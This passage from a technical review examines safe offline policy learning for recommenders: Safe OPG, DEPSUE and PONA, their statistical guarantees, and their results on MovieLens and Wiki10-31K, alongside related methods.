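The bound also stays valid when the new policy takes actions that the logs lack, as long as rewards cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Reweighting counts the rewards of missing actions as zero, so it can only underestimate them. This makes the bound very conservative for policies that use new actions. The clinic's half-app policy has an estimate of 0.24 before any margin is subtracted, so it fails no matter how well the app works.

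For a more realistic test, Thomas and colleagues used data from a large company's website to build a simulator in which each visitor sees up to 20 advertisements. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and a proposed one about 0.086. With 2 million simulated visitors, the 95% lower bound on the new policy reached 0.077, just enough to confirm an improvement. The company had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data in days or weeks, but a smaller site might need years.

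### One test on fresh records

A lower bound's 5% failure probability holds only if the policy was chosen without looking at the records used to compute the bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) explain why in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. If an engineer tests two policies on the same data and deploys one that passes, either test could go wrong, so the chance of an error can reach 10%. Searching through thousands of policies raises it much further.

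Their algorithm therefore uses a fifth of the records to search for one candidate and keeps the rest for a single test. During the search, it predicts each policy's lower bound in the test and picks the policy with the best estimated value among those it predicts will pass. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

With few records, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data and then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing each candidate with the old policy. They choose the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest. In the car task, the strict version of the algorithm could find an improvement with 900 logged runs, and mixing reduced the number of runs needed to 400.

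They also run the algorithm repeatedly as new data come in, and each test adds a chance of error. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the total failure probability over k tests from 2δ to kδ. Ten tests at 5% each could therefore have a combined failure probability of up to 50%.

The version Thomas and colleagues recommend in practice partly breaks their own rule by reusing test records that have already influenced which policies ran and what data came in afterwards. They acknowledge that this can bias later tests, but they expect the effect to be small compared with how conservative the bound is. Their experiments support this expectation. The method wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of trials in the car task, against an allowed 5%, and never in the other two tasks.

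### How Safe OPG trains a policy

Safe OPG splits the log into two equal parts, or folds. Its policy is a neural network that maps a user's features to a probability for every item, and training adjusts the network in small steps to increase

V̂(π) + λR(π), where R(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ log π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

The first term is the policy's value according to a reward model, which uses item features such as genre and year to predict how a user will respond. The model can therefore also make predictions for new items, though no logged rewards exist to check them against.

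The second term, R, favors imitating logged choices that turned out well. A policy that maximized R alone would choose each action in proportion to its share of logged rewards. In the clinic, 240 confirmations came from texts and 120 from calls, so this policy would text two thirds of patients and phone one third. Its value is 0.40, somewhat better than the old policy's 0.36. It would never use the app, because the app has no logged rewards and any probability given to it leaves less for texts and calls.

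The multiplier λ sets the strength of the imitation term. It starts at zero, and after each training step Safe OPG computes the policy's lower bound on the second fold and applies the update

λ ← max{ λ − η(V̂₋(π) − C), 0 }

where C is the floor and η is a step size of 0.01. A bound below the floor raises λ and pushes the policy toward successful logged choices, while a bound above the floor lowers it. The adjustment is slow. If the bound stays 0.02 below the floor, λ takes 5,000 of the 10,000 training steps to reach 1.

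Nothing so far encourages the policy to try new items. Kiyohara and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many items. They took the technique from earlier work on recommender systems, where a large online experiment had found that it helped long-term engagement. The value term becomes

(1 − α)V̂(π) + αH(π)

where H is the average of −log π(a|x) over the policy's own choices, and α is 0.1. Without the safety term, the best solution gives each item a probability proportional to exp(9q̂), where q̂ is its predicted reward. An item with a predicted success rate of 40% is then about six times as likely as one at 20%, but both have a chance. The bonus does not distinguish new items from old ones that the system rarely shows. How many new items it brings in depends largely on their predicted rewards.

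The parts of the method treat a new item very differently. The reward model may predict that it will do well, and the entropy bonus favors giving it some probability, but the imitation term discourages recommending it and the lower bound assigns it no value.

### Results with 200 new films

Kiyohara and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of about a million ratings by 6,000 users. They counted only five-star ratings as successes and trained a neural network to predict the probability of success for any user and film. They used this network to simulate users' responses, so they could compute every policy's true value.

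The experiment used 800 films that the logging policy could choose from and 200 that it could never show. The parameter β controlled how strongly the logging policy favored films the user would like. At −24 it strongly preferred films the user would dislike, at 0 it chose uniformly at random, and at 24 it strongly preferred films the user would like. Each of the seven β values had 30 runs, and each run had 500,000 logged recommendations. The floor was 95% of the average logged reward.

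Safe OPG had two competitors, both with the same entropy bonus. The naive method uses the reward model's predictions as they are. The conservative method trains the reward model with an adapted form of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic technique that lowers the predictions for randomly drawn films relative to those for logged films. Each cell below lists the results for the naive method, CQL and Safe OPG, in that order.

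| β | Logging policy's value | Runs below the floor, of 30 | Average relative value | Runs with at least 10% new films, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.200 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1.415 / 0.989 / 1.037 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| −16 | 0.213 | 0 / 17 / 0 | 1.329 / 0.960 / 1.063 | 6 / 2 / 1 |
| −8 | 0.234 | 0 / 19 / 0 | 1.162 / 0.942 / 1.074 | 14 / 9 / 28 |
| 0 | 0.253 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1.021 / 1.009 / 1.011 | 18 / 5 / 1 |
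| 8 | 0.268 | 21 / 0 / 0 | 0.927 / 1.043 / 0.982 | 21 / 5 / 0 |
| 16 | 0.280 | 30 / 1 / 0 | 0.863 / 1.016 / 0.981 | 17 / 5 / 0 |
| 24 | 0.289 | 30 / 3 / 0 | 0.813 / 0.999 / 0.982 | 11 / 4 / 0 |

Safe OPG stayed above the floor in all 210 runs. Its worst run had a relative value of 0.974. The naive method fell below the floor in 83 runs and CQL in 47.

But the naive method was clearly the best choice when the logging policy was poor. At β = −24 it had no violations and achieved 1.415 times the logging policy's value, compared with 1.037 times for Safe OPG. Picking logged films at random would have achieved about 1.27 times that value, so trying unfamiliar films carried little risk. Almost any change to a near-optimal policy lowers its value, and the naive method failed in every run at the two settings with the best logging policies.

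In absolute terms, the naive method learned worse policies when the logging policy was better. Their average value fell from about 0.283 at β = −24 to about 0.235 at β = 24. Kiyohara and colleagues found that the method's reward model predicted about the same success for new films as for logged ones. When the log contains mostly films that suit their viewers, the model therefore overrates mediocre new films.

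CQL failed mainly in the opposite situation, when the logging policy preferred bad films. Its penalty favors films that appear often in the log, which helps when the logging policy chose them well. When it chose badly, the penalty raised the predictions for the bad films, and the learned policy could end up worse than the logging policy. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions therefore did not guarantee safety, even relative to a poor baseline.

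Safe OPG reached 10% new films in 30 of its 210 runs, and 28 of these were at β = −8. At that setting, the logging policy was poor enough to leave room for improvement and random enough to provide evidence about many films. At β = −24, the logging policy was worse but also much less random. This can't be the whole explanation, because a uniformly random logging policy also led to only one such run. The 10% cutoff may exaggerate the contrast, since a policy with 9% new films counts the same as one with none.

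At the three best settings, Safe OPG lost about 2% of the logging policy's value and never reached 10% new films. A company that cared only about immediate success would have done better to keep the logging policy. Safe OPG used a training step size of 0.001 and the naive method used 0.1, so slower training may account for some of the difference between their results.

### Why so few new films get through

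Counting new films as worthless has a large effect, which can be worked out by hand. The best logging policy has a value of 0.289 and a floor of about 0.275. Kiyohara and colleagues drew the new films at random, so a randomly picked new film should succeed about as often as a randomly picked logged film, whose success rate is 0.253.

Suppose a policy shows each user a random new film with probability p and otherwise follows the old policy. Its true value is 0.289(1 − p) + 0.253p, which stays above the floor when p is below about 40%. An engineer who knew the true values could therefore replace about 40% of the old policy's recommendations with random new films and lose no more than 5% of the successes.

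The lower bound has no term for the new films. With 250,000 records in the test fold and a failure probability of 0.05, it is about 0.2865(1 − p), and p can be no higher than about 4%. Sampling noise explains little of this limit. Unlimited records would raise it only to 5%, because a policy that is allowed to lose 5% of its value can give at most 5% of its choices to films that add nothing to the bound.

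A policy can make room for more new films by choosing better among the logged ones, but the best logging policy already earns 94% of the highest value any policy could reach. Even if Safe OPG chose perfectly among the logged films, it could give each user new films at most 11% of the time. The 10% mark was therefore almost out of reach at that setting, however good the new films were. Showing new films mainly to users who rarely like the old ones would help somewhat, because it lowers the bound less.

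With the worst logging policy, the gap is even wider. Randomly chosen new films would beat the old policy, so a safety constraint based on true values would allow a policy to show only those. The naive method benefited from this without any evidence that new films would do better.

### Does the guarantee hold?

The lower bound requires a policy that does not depend on the second fold. The final policy does depend on it, because the second fold determines the multiplier at each of the 10,000 steps and the multiplier changes the policy. Kiyohara and colleagues describe their procedure as meeting the requirement on the grounds that the training steps use only the first fold. If the second fold happens to make a risky policy look safe, the multiplier falls and training can settle on that policy. Thomas and colleagues accepted a weaker form of this problem, in which old test records influenced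 a limited number of later tests.

Safe OPG also has no final test. It returns whatever policy it has after the last step and has no equivalent of "No Solution Found".

Kiyohara and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the training problem has a balance point at which the policy's bound on the second fold is above the floor. They don't prove that the bound is still reliable after so much reuse, or that 10,000 steps are enough to reach the balance point. They assume, among other things, that enough imitation always brings the bound above the floor. That is reasonable with 250,000 records, but it fails in the clinic, where the policy that texts two thirds of patients and phones the rest has a lower bound of about 0.336, just under the floor of 0.342.

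The 210 runs without a violation are good evidence that the method is safe in this simulation, although 30 such runs at any single setting are still compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 10%. They are weaker evidence for the statistical guarantee, because counting new films as zero in the bound adds a separate safety margin. If 3% of recommendations are new films that succeed a quarter of the time, this margin is about 0.0076, while the statistical margin at the best logging policy is only about 0.0025. The extra margin could easily hide a bias from reusing the second fold, and it would disappear in a system where new items could do active harm.

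The problem would be easy to fix. The simplest way is to keep a third fold for one final test and return to the old policy if the new one fails. Another is to choose, say, 20 values of λ in advance, train a policy for each on the first fold alone, and test all 20 on the second with bounds that hold simultaneously. Dividing the failure probability among 20 tests widens the main margin by only about 35%.

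*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses simultaneous bounds in this way for language models that generate N answers and return the highest-scoring one. Its selection rule picks N above 1 only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive, and otherwise keeps the existing behavior, N = 1. The bounds must hold simultaneously because the rule compares all the candidate values of N on the same data. Even with simultaneous bounds, the no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds in the limit of large samples.

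### Checking a finished policy

A company might instead train with the naive method and check the learned policy before deployment. Kiyohara and colleagues tried this with 50,000 fresh records from the logging policy. A learned policy passed if its estimated value exceeded the logging policy's average reward. They compared three ways to estimate this value: the reward model's predictions, reweighting, and a doubly robust estimate, which starts from the predictions and uses reweighted rewards to correct their errors on logged actions.

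The paper's error labels appear to be reversed. Its null hypothesis is that the new policy is no better than the old one, so approving a bad policy would normally be a type I error, but in the discussion it is type II. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of safe and unsafe policies in the main experiment, which supports interpreting them by outcome rather than by label, as follows.

| Estimate used for the check | Unsafe naive policies approved, of 83 | Safe naive policies rejected, of 127 | Unsafe CQL policies approved, of 47 | Safe CQL policies rejected, of 163 |
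|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 83 | 0 | 47 | 6 |
| Reweighting | 8 | 99 | 15 | 68 |
| Doubly robust | 60 | 24 | 22 | 34 |

Every unsafe policy passed the safety check under the reward model, as expected, since the policies were trained to maximize its predictions, errors included. The doubly robust estimate corrects those predictions only for logged films and relies on them for new ones, so most of the unsafe naive policies still passed. Under reweighting, most of the naive policies failed, safe or unsafe, because new films add nothing to their estimated value. A larger share of the CQL policies passed, including about a third of the unsafe ones. Kiyohara and colleagues attribute reweighting's inconsistency to high variance.

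They conclude that safety has to be part of training. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because all three checks used a plain estimate with no margin for error. A lower bound computed once on fresh records would provide the guarantee these checks lack. It would still reject many good policies that recommend new films, which is a reason to account for the bound during training, as Thomas and colleagues do when they search for candidates likely to pass.

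### Alternatives to counting zero

Assigning zero value to missing actions causes most of the loss of novelty. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three other ways of handling deficient actions, which the logging policy takes in some contexts but not in others.

Banning the missing actions is awkward in practice because the system has to compute the old policy's probabilities for every new request to know which actions to exclude. After several rounds of updates, it has to consult every earlier policy as well. Banning also benefited least from additional data in the experiments.

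Using a reward model to fill gaps in the logged data worked well when the model was accurate. When Sachdeva and colleagues withheld some of the model's input features, performance dropped substantially, and the doubly robust version also did worse. These methods include no check for whether the model is wrong about actions missing from its training data.

The third approach caps the total probability that a policy may give to missing actions, and it needs no reward model. Sachdeva and colleagues enforce the cap by shifting all the logged rewards. Subtracting a constant k from each reward before reweighting ranks policies, on average, by

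V̂(π) + kD(π)

where D is the share of the policy's choices that are missing from the logs. The constant therefore acts as an assumed reward for every missing action. In the clinic, the half-app policy scores 0.24 + 0.5k and the mostly-calls policy scores 0.54, so the half-app policy wins only if k is above 0.6. An engineer can train policies with several values of k and keep one whose share of missing actions is within the cap.

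If nobody has a particular cap in mind, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest using an extreme policy to choose k. In each context, this policy puts as much probability as it can on the actions that the logging policy took least often, while keeping every importance weight at 100 or below. They use its estimated value in place of the unknown reward of actions the logging policy never took. This assumes that those actions are about as good as the ones it almost never took.

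That assumption has little justification for films that are simply new. Kishimoto and colleagues argue more generally that methods for deficient actions cannot handle entirely new actions. A cap still limits how often a policy shows new films, but the shifted rewards provide no basis for choosing among the 200 of them.

A tighter lower bound would also help. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) derives one from an imaginary betting game. To test whether a policy's value could be as low as some number ν, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets part of it on each logged record. The bet gains money if the weighted reward is above ν and loses money if it is below. If ν were the true value, the gambler could not expect to profit, and the chance of the money ever reaching 1/δ would be at most δ. Any ν for which the money does reach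 1/δ is therefore implausibly low, and the lower bound is the smallest remaining value.

This bound adapts to the spread of the weighted rewards without a clipping threshold. Ryu and colleagues found that choosing policies with it outperformed existing selection methods. It still uses weighted rewards from the log, so a new film counts as zero. In the MovieLens example, a perfect bound would raise the permitted share of random new films from about 4% to 5%. The benefit would be greater with a small log, where the statistical margins are wide.

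*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) penalizes policies for weak evidence in the logs. It is designed for two-stage recommenders, in which one program draws up a short list of items and another chooses from it. Changing the first program changes what the second can show, so a promising combination may depend on items that the old system rarely displayed. CASP subtracts a penalty from each combination's estimated value, based on the average squared importance weight. It chooses from a fixed library of policies, and its statistical guarantee accounts for the number of policies in that library. In simulations and a test built on the same MovieLens ratings, it picked better-supported policies when those with high estimated values were not the ones with good evidence. But the guarantee assumes that every policy in the library stays within the support of the logs, which rules out new items.

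None of these refinements provides evidence about a film that nobody has seen. A recommender can get that evidence by showing a few new films and learning from users' responses, which is the basis of Kiyohara and colleagues' second method. Otherwise it has to predict the new films' value from features they share with older films.

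## DEPSUE: allowing more new actions over several deployments

Safe OPG learns its policy before any user has responded to a new film. Kiyohara and colleagues designed their second method, Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning for Safe User Exploration (DEPSUE), for companies that can replace their policy a few times. The company runs each policy for a while, then uses the new log to train the next one. The first policy is as cautious as Safe OPG's, and later ones may show more new items if the earlier ones did well.

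### How earlier results loosen the constraint

Training works as it does in Safe OPG, except that the high-confidence lower bound has to reach a different target. The kth policy has to satisfy

V̂₋(πₖ) > kC − (V̄₁ + … + V̄ₖ₋₁)

Here C is the safety floor, V̂₋ is the lower bound computed from the latest log, and V̄ⱼ is the average reward that deployment j earned. The average over all deployments so far should then stay above the floor. The first policy has no earlier deployments, so its target is the floor itself. Each later target is the floor minus the total surplus that earlier deployments earned above it. Kiyohara and colleagues call this surplus the safety margin.

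Suppose the floor is 0.95 times the logging policy's value, and the first two deployments achieve relative values of 1.10 and 1.08. Their surpluses are 0.15 and 0.13, so the third policy only has to exceed 0.95 − 0.28 = 0.67. If the first deployment had instead achieved only 0.93, the second would have to exceed 0.97 to make up the shortfall.

A company can limit how much surplus it carries forward. In one experiment, Kiyohara and colleagues counted each deployment's value as at most 1.05 times the logging policy's value. With that cap, the two surpluses in the example shrink to 0.10 each, and the third policy's value must exceed 0.75.

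### Two reasons later policies can be newer

The safety margin leaves room for mistakes, so a policy can try new actions without any evidence that they are good. Suppose a policy would achieve 1.10 by using only actions in the log, and the lower bound counts new actions as worth nothing. Ignoring sampling noise, the policy could give new actions about 14% of its choices under a floor of 0.95. With a target of 0.67, it could give them 39%, or 32% if the cap applies.

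The fresh logs supply that evidence. Suppose the appointment clinic first deploys a policy that phones 90% of patients and sends the other 10% an app notification. Of 1,000 reminders, the 900 calls lead to 540 confirmations and the 100 notifications lead to 50. The clinic then considers splitting patients evenly between calls and the app. The original log contains no notifications, so it gives this policy an estimated value of 0.30, which is below the floor of 0.342 even before any allowance for noise. The new log gives an estimate of 0.55 and a lower bound of about 0.42, so the policy passes without using any of the safety margin.

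If only 5 of the 100 notifications had led to a confirmation, the new log would have been evidence against using the app, but the margin would still have allowed a good deal of use. The two effects can therefore conflict, and a company would want to know which one caused a rise in novelty. The experiments can't separate them, because each extra deployment adds to both.

Extra deployments also make the safety test less precise. Kiyohara and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed in the MovieLens experiment, so with five deployments each log had 100,000 records instead of 500,000. This makes the test's main allowance for sampling noise about 2.2 times as wide. The formula also uses only the latest log for the lower bound and includes older logs only as a total of past rewards.

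### What an average permits

A third deployment at 0.67 would satisfy the safety constraint despite earning a third less than the old policy. The permitted loss also grows with success. After seven deployments at 1.10, the eighth could earn nothing and still satisfy the constraint. If credit were capped at 1.05 per deployment, this would take ten deployments at 1.10.

The formula weights each deployment equally, however many people it affects. In the example, the average per user is 0.95 if the three deployments serve equal numbers of users, but about 0.74 if the third runs ten times as long as each of the others. If a company uses up its margin on the final policy and then leaves that policy running, the average per user will also fall below the floor.

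*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this kind of offsetting, called error cancellation, in algorithms that learn while operating under a constraint. An algorithm can break the constraint in every second episode and still have a total violation of zero if it is overly careful in the other episodes. The paper points out that driving very cautiously today does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall yesterday. Its stricter measure adds up only the shortfalls. In the example, this gives 0.28, while the surpluses and the shortfall sum to zero.

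Averaging makes sense for revenue. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that can afford to lose up to 10% of its usual income while it tries out new versions of its website. Their algorithm keeps a running budget. Each use of the old page adds 10% of that page's expected reward to the budget, and each use of a worthless new page subtracts 90% of the same amount, so nine uses of the old page offset one complete failure. The algorithm tries a new page only if a pessimistic estimate of the budget would stay at zero or above. It checks this before every visit, so it can stop trying new pages as soon as the budget runs low, whereas DEPSUE keeps the same policy for a whole deployment.

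DEPSUE's averaging over policies makes more sense when a later gain can repair an earlier loss. A music service that plays some unpopular songs this month can make up the lost listening next month, and the same company takes the loss and the gain. But some listeners may leave during the bad month and never hear the better recommendations. When the harm is an injury, a wrong treatment or an unjustified detention, a good result for somebody else does not compensate the person harmed. A floor on policy value already averages over the people served by one policy, and DEPSUE also averages over policies.

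Other papers set stricter rules. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every round to reach a set fraction of the baseline's reward, so a surplus never carries over. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that each policy be nearly as good as the one before it. In the example, the third policy would have to come close to 1.08. But small losses can add up under that rule. If each policy may be 0.02 worse than the last, twenty replacements could lower the value by 0.40, which a fixed floor would not allow.

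*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) enforces a limit on the cost that builds up during each episode. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy learned from logs or a simulator. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the robot took the proposed action and then returned to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, it may try an action with a forecast of 5 but not one with a forecast of 7. Unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next episode. The guarantee depends on the cautious policy being safe to begin with.

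A company that likes DEPSUE's flexibility could also set a minimum for each deployment. If that minimum were 0.85, the third policy in the example would have to exceed 0.85 instead of 0.67.

### Results on MovieLens

Kiyohara and colleagues repeated their MovieLens simulation with one, two and five deployments. DEPSUE with one deployment is the same as Safe OPG. They kept counting the 200 added films as new even after the first deployment had shown them, so the novelty figures always refer to films that the original policy could not show. Higher values of β again mean a better logging policy, and β = 0 means a uniformly random one.

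| β | Average relative value with 1 / 2 / 5 deployments | Worst run with 5 | Runs below the floor with 5, of 30 | Runs with at least 10% new films with 1 / 5, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 1.037 / 1.141 / 1.254 | 1.174 | 0 | 0 / 15 |
| −16 | 1.063 / 1.145 / 1.201 | 1.089 | 0 | 1 / 15 |
| −8 | 1.074 / 1.102 / 1.104 | 1.079 | 0 | 28 / 27 |
| 0 | 1.011 / 1.011 / 1.015 | 0.991 | 0 | 1 / 29 |
| 8 | 0.982 / 0.969 / 0.972 | 0.944 | 1 | 0 / 16 |
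| 16 | 0.981 / 0.972 / 0.978 | 0.936 | 3 | 0 / 1 |
| 24 | 0.982 / 0.982 / 0.982 | 0.950 | 1 | 0 / 0 |

With five deployments, 103 of DEPSUE's 210 runs reached 10% new films, compared with 30 for Safe OPG. The naive method reached that mark in 91 runs, but many of those policies were unsafe. Its share of new films also varied widely between runs. At β = 0 it averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, because the share depended on how the reward model happened to rate those films in each run.

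DEPSUE also recovered much of the value that Safe OPG had given up when the logging policy was bad, though at β = −24 it still fell short of the naive method's 1.415.

Kiyohara and colleagues explain that a poor logging policy leads to a large safety margin, while a random one makes the lower bound easier to raise. In the table, randomness seems to matter more for novelty. At β = −24, the surplus was about 0.30 but the log was nearly deterministic, and half the runs reached 10% new films. At β = 0, the surplus was about 0.07, but 29 of 30 runs reached 10%. With two deployments at that setting, all 30 did. At β = −8, one deployment did about as well as five, and two did somewhat worse, with 21 runs reaching 10%.

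No runs violated the safety constraint with two deployments. With five deployments, 5 of 210 runs did, all under good logging policies. The most at any one setting was 3 of 30, and 30 runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The shortfalls were small. DEPSUE's worst run had a relative value of 0.936, compared with 0.684 for the naive method and 0.819 for CQL.

Several features of the method could explain why violations appeared only with five deployments. There are more safety tests, each using a smaller log and reusing its test fold thousands of times during training. The formula also uses plain averages of past rewards, with no allowance for noise. The extra margin that Safe OPG gained by counting new films as zero shrinks once those films appear in the logs, so any bias from reusing the test fold would begin to show.

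### Results on Wiki10-31K

The second experiment used Wiki10-31K, a collection of about 20,000 documents with 31,000 possible labels. Kiyohara and colleagues turned it into a recommendation problem in which the system picks one label for each document. They kept 10,000 labels, 8,000 familiar and 2,000 new. Each document has few correct labels. Picking a correct label earned a reward 80% of the time, and picking a wrong one earned a reward 20% of the time.

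Each logging policy chose either a classifier's best guess or a random familiar label. The random share was 80% for the poor policy, 50% for the medium one and 20% for the near-optimal one. The experiments also included a very simple alternative, which follows the logging policy 95% of the time and picks a random new label the other 5%. It needs no lower bound to be safe, because rewards can't be negative and it therefore keeps at least 95% of the logging policy's value even if every new label fails.

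Each cell lists the runs below the floor (of 30), the relative value and the share of new actions.

| Method | Poor logging policy | Medium | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive method | 30 / 0.837 / 0.167 | 30 / 0.674 / 0.123 | 30 / 0.563 / 0.131 |
| CQL | 30 / 0.843 / 0.284 | 30 / 0.689 / 0.254 | 30 / 0.592 / 0.301 |
| 5% random exploration | 0 / 0.992 / 0.050 | 0 / 0.984 / 0.050 | 0 / 0.978 / 0.050 |
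| DEPSUE, 1 deployment | 0 / 1.094 / 0.091 | 0 / 1.099 / 0.032 | 0 / 1.038 / 0.011 |
| DEPSUE, 2 deployments | 0 / 1.057 / 0.100 | 0 / 1.087 / 0.036 | 0 / 1.030 / 0.011 |
| DEPSUE, 5 deployments | 0 / 1.032 / 0.108 | 0 / 1.010 / 0.067 | 2 / 0.968 / 0.024 |

With near-optimal logs, 5% random exploration beats five deployments of DEPSUE on every measure. It shows more new labels (0.050 against 0.024), has a higher value (0.978 against 0.968) and never falls below the floor, whereas DEPSUE falls below it twice. With poor logs, DEPSUE has about twice the novelty (0.108 against 0.050) and a higher value (1.032 against 0.992), and neither method falls below the floor. DEPSUE also leads with medium logs, though by a smaller amount on novelty.

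The "near-optimal" logging policy succeeds an estimated 36% of the time. This estimate comes from the results for random exploration, which imply that a random new label earns about 56% as much as the logging policy. A random label is almost always wrong and so succeeds about 20% of the time. A perfect policy would reach 80%, so a lack of room for improvement is unlikely to explain DEPSUE's difficulty. The near-optimal policy picks any particular label at random only once in 40,000 decisions, so its log contains very little evidence about alternatives to the classifier's guess.

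The same calculation shows that the reward model had learned too little for the naive method to beat random guessing. Random new labels earn about 84%, 68% and 56% as much as the three logging policies, and the naive method's relative values are almost identical.

This may explain why DEPSUE's value falls as the number of deployments rises. With near-optimal logs, going from one deployment to five adds 1.3 percentage points of new labels and lowers the relative value by 0.070. Even if all the new labels had failed, they would account for a loss of only about 0.014. The constraint doesn't reserve the safety margin for new actions. A looser target reduces the weight on imitation, which gives the reward model more influence over every choice, including those among familiar labels. When the reward model is bad, mistakes among familiar labels can use up much of the margin.

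A company could use its surplus to try new labels directly, for example by following the policy from a single deployment of DEPSUE 95% of the time and picking a random new label otherwise. Kiyohara and colleagues did not test this mixture, but its average results can be calculated from theirs because, for single decisions, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of its policies' values.

| Logging policy | Mixture: value / share of new actions | DEPSUE, 5 deployments: value / share of new actions |
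|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1.081 / 0.136 | 1.032 / 0.108 |
| Medium | 1.078 / 0.080 | 1.010 / 0.067 |
| Near-optimal | 1.014 / 0.060 | 0.968 / 0.024 |

The mixture does better in all three cases and needs only one deployment. It would stay above the floor on average even if the random labels earned nothing. The case for repeated deployment is therefore weak on this dataset. It is stronger on MovieLens, where item features such as genre and year gave the reward model more information and relative value rose with each deployment under poor logging policies.

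### How many deployments a system needs

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues introduced the idea of counting deployments in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020). They argue that in areas such as medicine and robotics, checking and installing a new policy can cost more than collecting data with it. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't account for this cost. One standard algorithm changes its policy after every step, so it needs 100,000 to 500,000 deployments on common robot simulations.

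The paper's algorithm, BREMEN, needed 5 to 10 deployments. After each one, it trains several models of the environment on all the data so far, resets the policy to an imitation of the one that just ran, and improves it in small steps using the models. Starting from a random policy, it learned to control four simulated robots with 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data per deployment. Two established offline methods often made little progress on the same schedule, so repeated deployment alone is not enough. BREMEN has no safety floor, and a random starting policy would be unacceptable in most of the applications that motivate it.

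Huang and colleagues prove that if each deployment collects a realistic amount of data, the number of deployments needed for a task with H steps grows roughly in proportion to H in the worst case, however well the system explores. The system can't study late stages until it knows how to reach them, so each deployment extends what it knows by only a few steps. In a course of medical treatment, for instance, patients may drop out if the second stage doesn't help them, leaving few records from which to learn about the third.

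A recommender that treats every choice as separate solves a one-step problem, so this barrier does not apply, and two to five deployments can plausibly be enough. The results would not apply to a service where today's recommendation changes what a user wants next month.

Huang and colleagues also sketch a safe version of their approach, in which a cautious policy handles most runs in each deployment and an exploratory policy handles a small share α. The loss from exploration is then at most proportional to α, but the system needs about 1/α times as much data. The 5% random exploration in the Wiki10-31K experiment has the same structure, with the logging policy as the cautious policy.

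### The offline policy as a starting point

DEPSUE treats a policy learned from logs as one stage in a longer process. Ni and colleagues argue in 2026 that when a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline learning should aim to produce an "adaptive prior", a starting point that later experience can revise. Such a policy needs memory of what has happened since deployment, enough exploration to try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself when they fail. They propose to judge it by its total reward over several episodes, which gives credit for an early loss that leads to a later gain.

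In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment in which they trained agents on logs of a two-option game. One option succeeded half the time, and the other never appeared in the logs. With a strong enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent always chose the familiar option. An agent without the penalty tried the unknown option briefly and then settled on whichever was better. It scored slightly lower than the penalized agent when the unknown option was worse and much higher when it was better.

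A safety floor would limit how long that trial could last. Over 100 rounds, the familiar option earns 50 on average, so a floor at 95% of that allows a loss of 2.5. If the unknown option might be worthless, the agent can safely try it only five times, which is too few to reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one. The agent without the penalty was expected to do well on average, but it also had no guarantee against a harmful option.

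On 33 larger benchmark datasets, the version of this approach for longer tasks performed about as well overall as leading conservative methods. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality logs and with medium-quality logs that had moderate coverage. This agrees with the MovieLens results, where additional deployments raised the value most when the logging policy was poor.

The first policy can also limit which actions later policies can learn. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that first imitate demonstrations and then improve through practice. If a demonstrator uses an action 5% of the time in a certain state, the chance that 20 demonstrations never include it is about 36%. Exact imitation then gives the action zero probability, and practice based on that policy can't rediscover it. The paper's method instead imitates the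 range of behavior consistent with the demonstrations, so it spreads its choices more widely where demonstrations are scarce. This made later learning more efficient on simulated and real robots without reducing initial performance. But the method preserves actions the demonstrator might have taken, so it helps little with actions that didn't exist at the time.

DEPSUE only partly fits the description of an adaptive prior. Its policies don't learn while they run, so they can't be corrected until the next deployment. Its objective also has no term for the information gained by trying a new action, so it scores an untried film no higher than an equally promising film with thousands of showings. A planner that took the next log into account would favor the untried film, because learning that it is good would improve every later deployment.

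## PONA: predicting the value of new actions from their features

A company that can't test new items on its users can compare them with older ones. Kishimoto and colleagues describe each action by a list of features and treat a new action as an unseen combination of features that have each appeared before. A film service might describe a thumbnail by its characters and the position and size of its title. It may never have shown a man and a woman above a large title, but it has records of other thumbnails with a man and a woman, and of others with large titles. Policy Optimization for Effective New Actions (PONA) uses those records to estimate the value of the new combination.

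### Adding up the features

Suppose a film service has shown three thumbnails equally often, with these click rates:

| | Small title | Large title |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Face | 0.15 | never shown |

Replacing the landscape with a face adds 0.05, and enlarging the title adds 0.02. If the two effects add up, a face with a large title will have a click rate of 0.17, the highest of the four.

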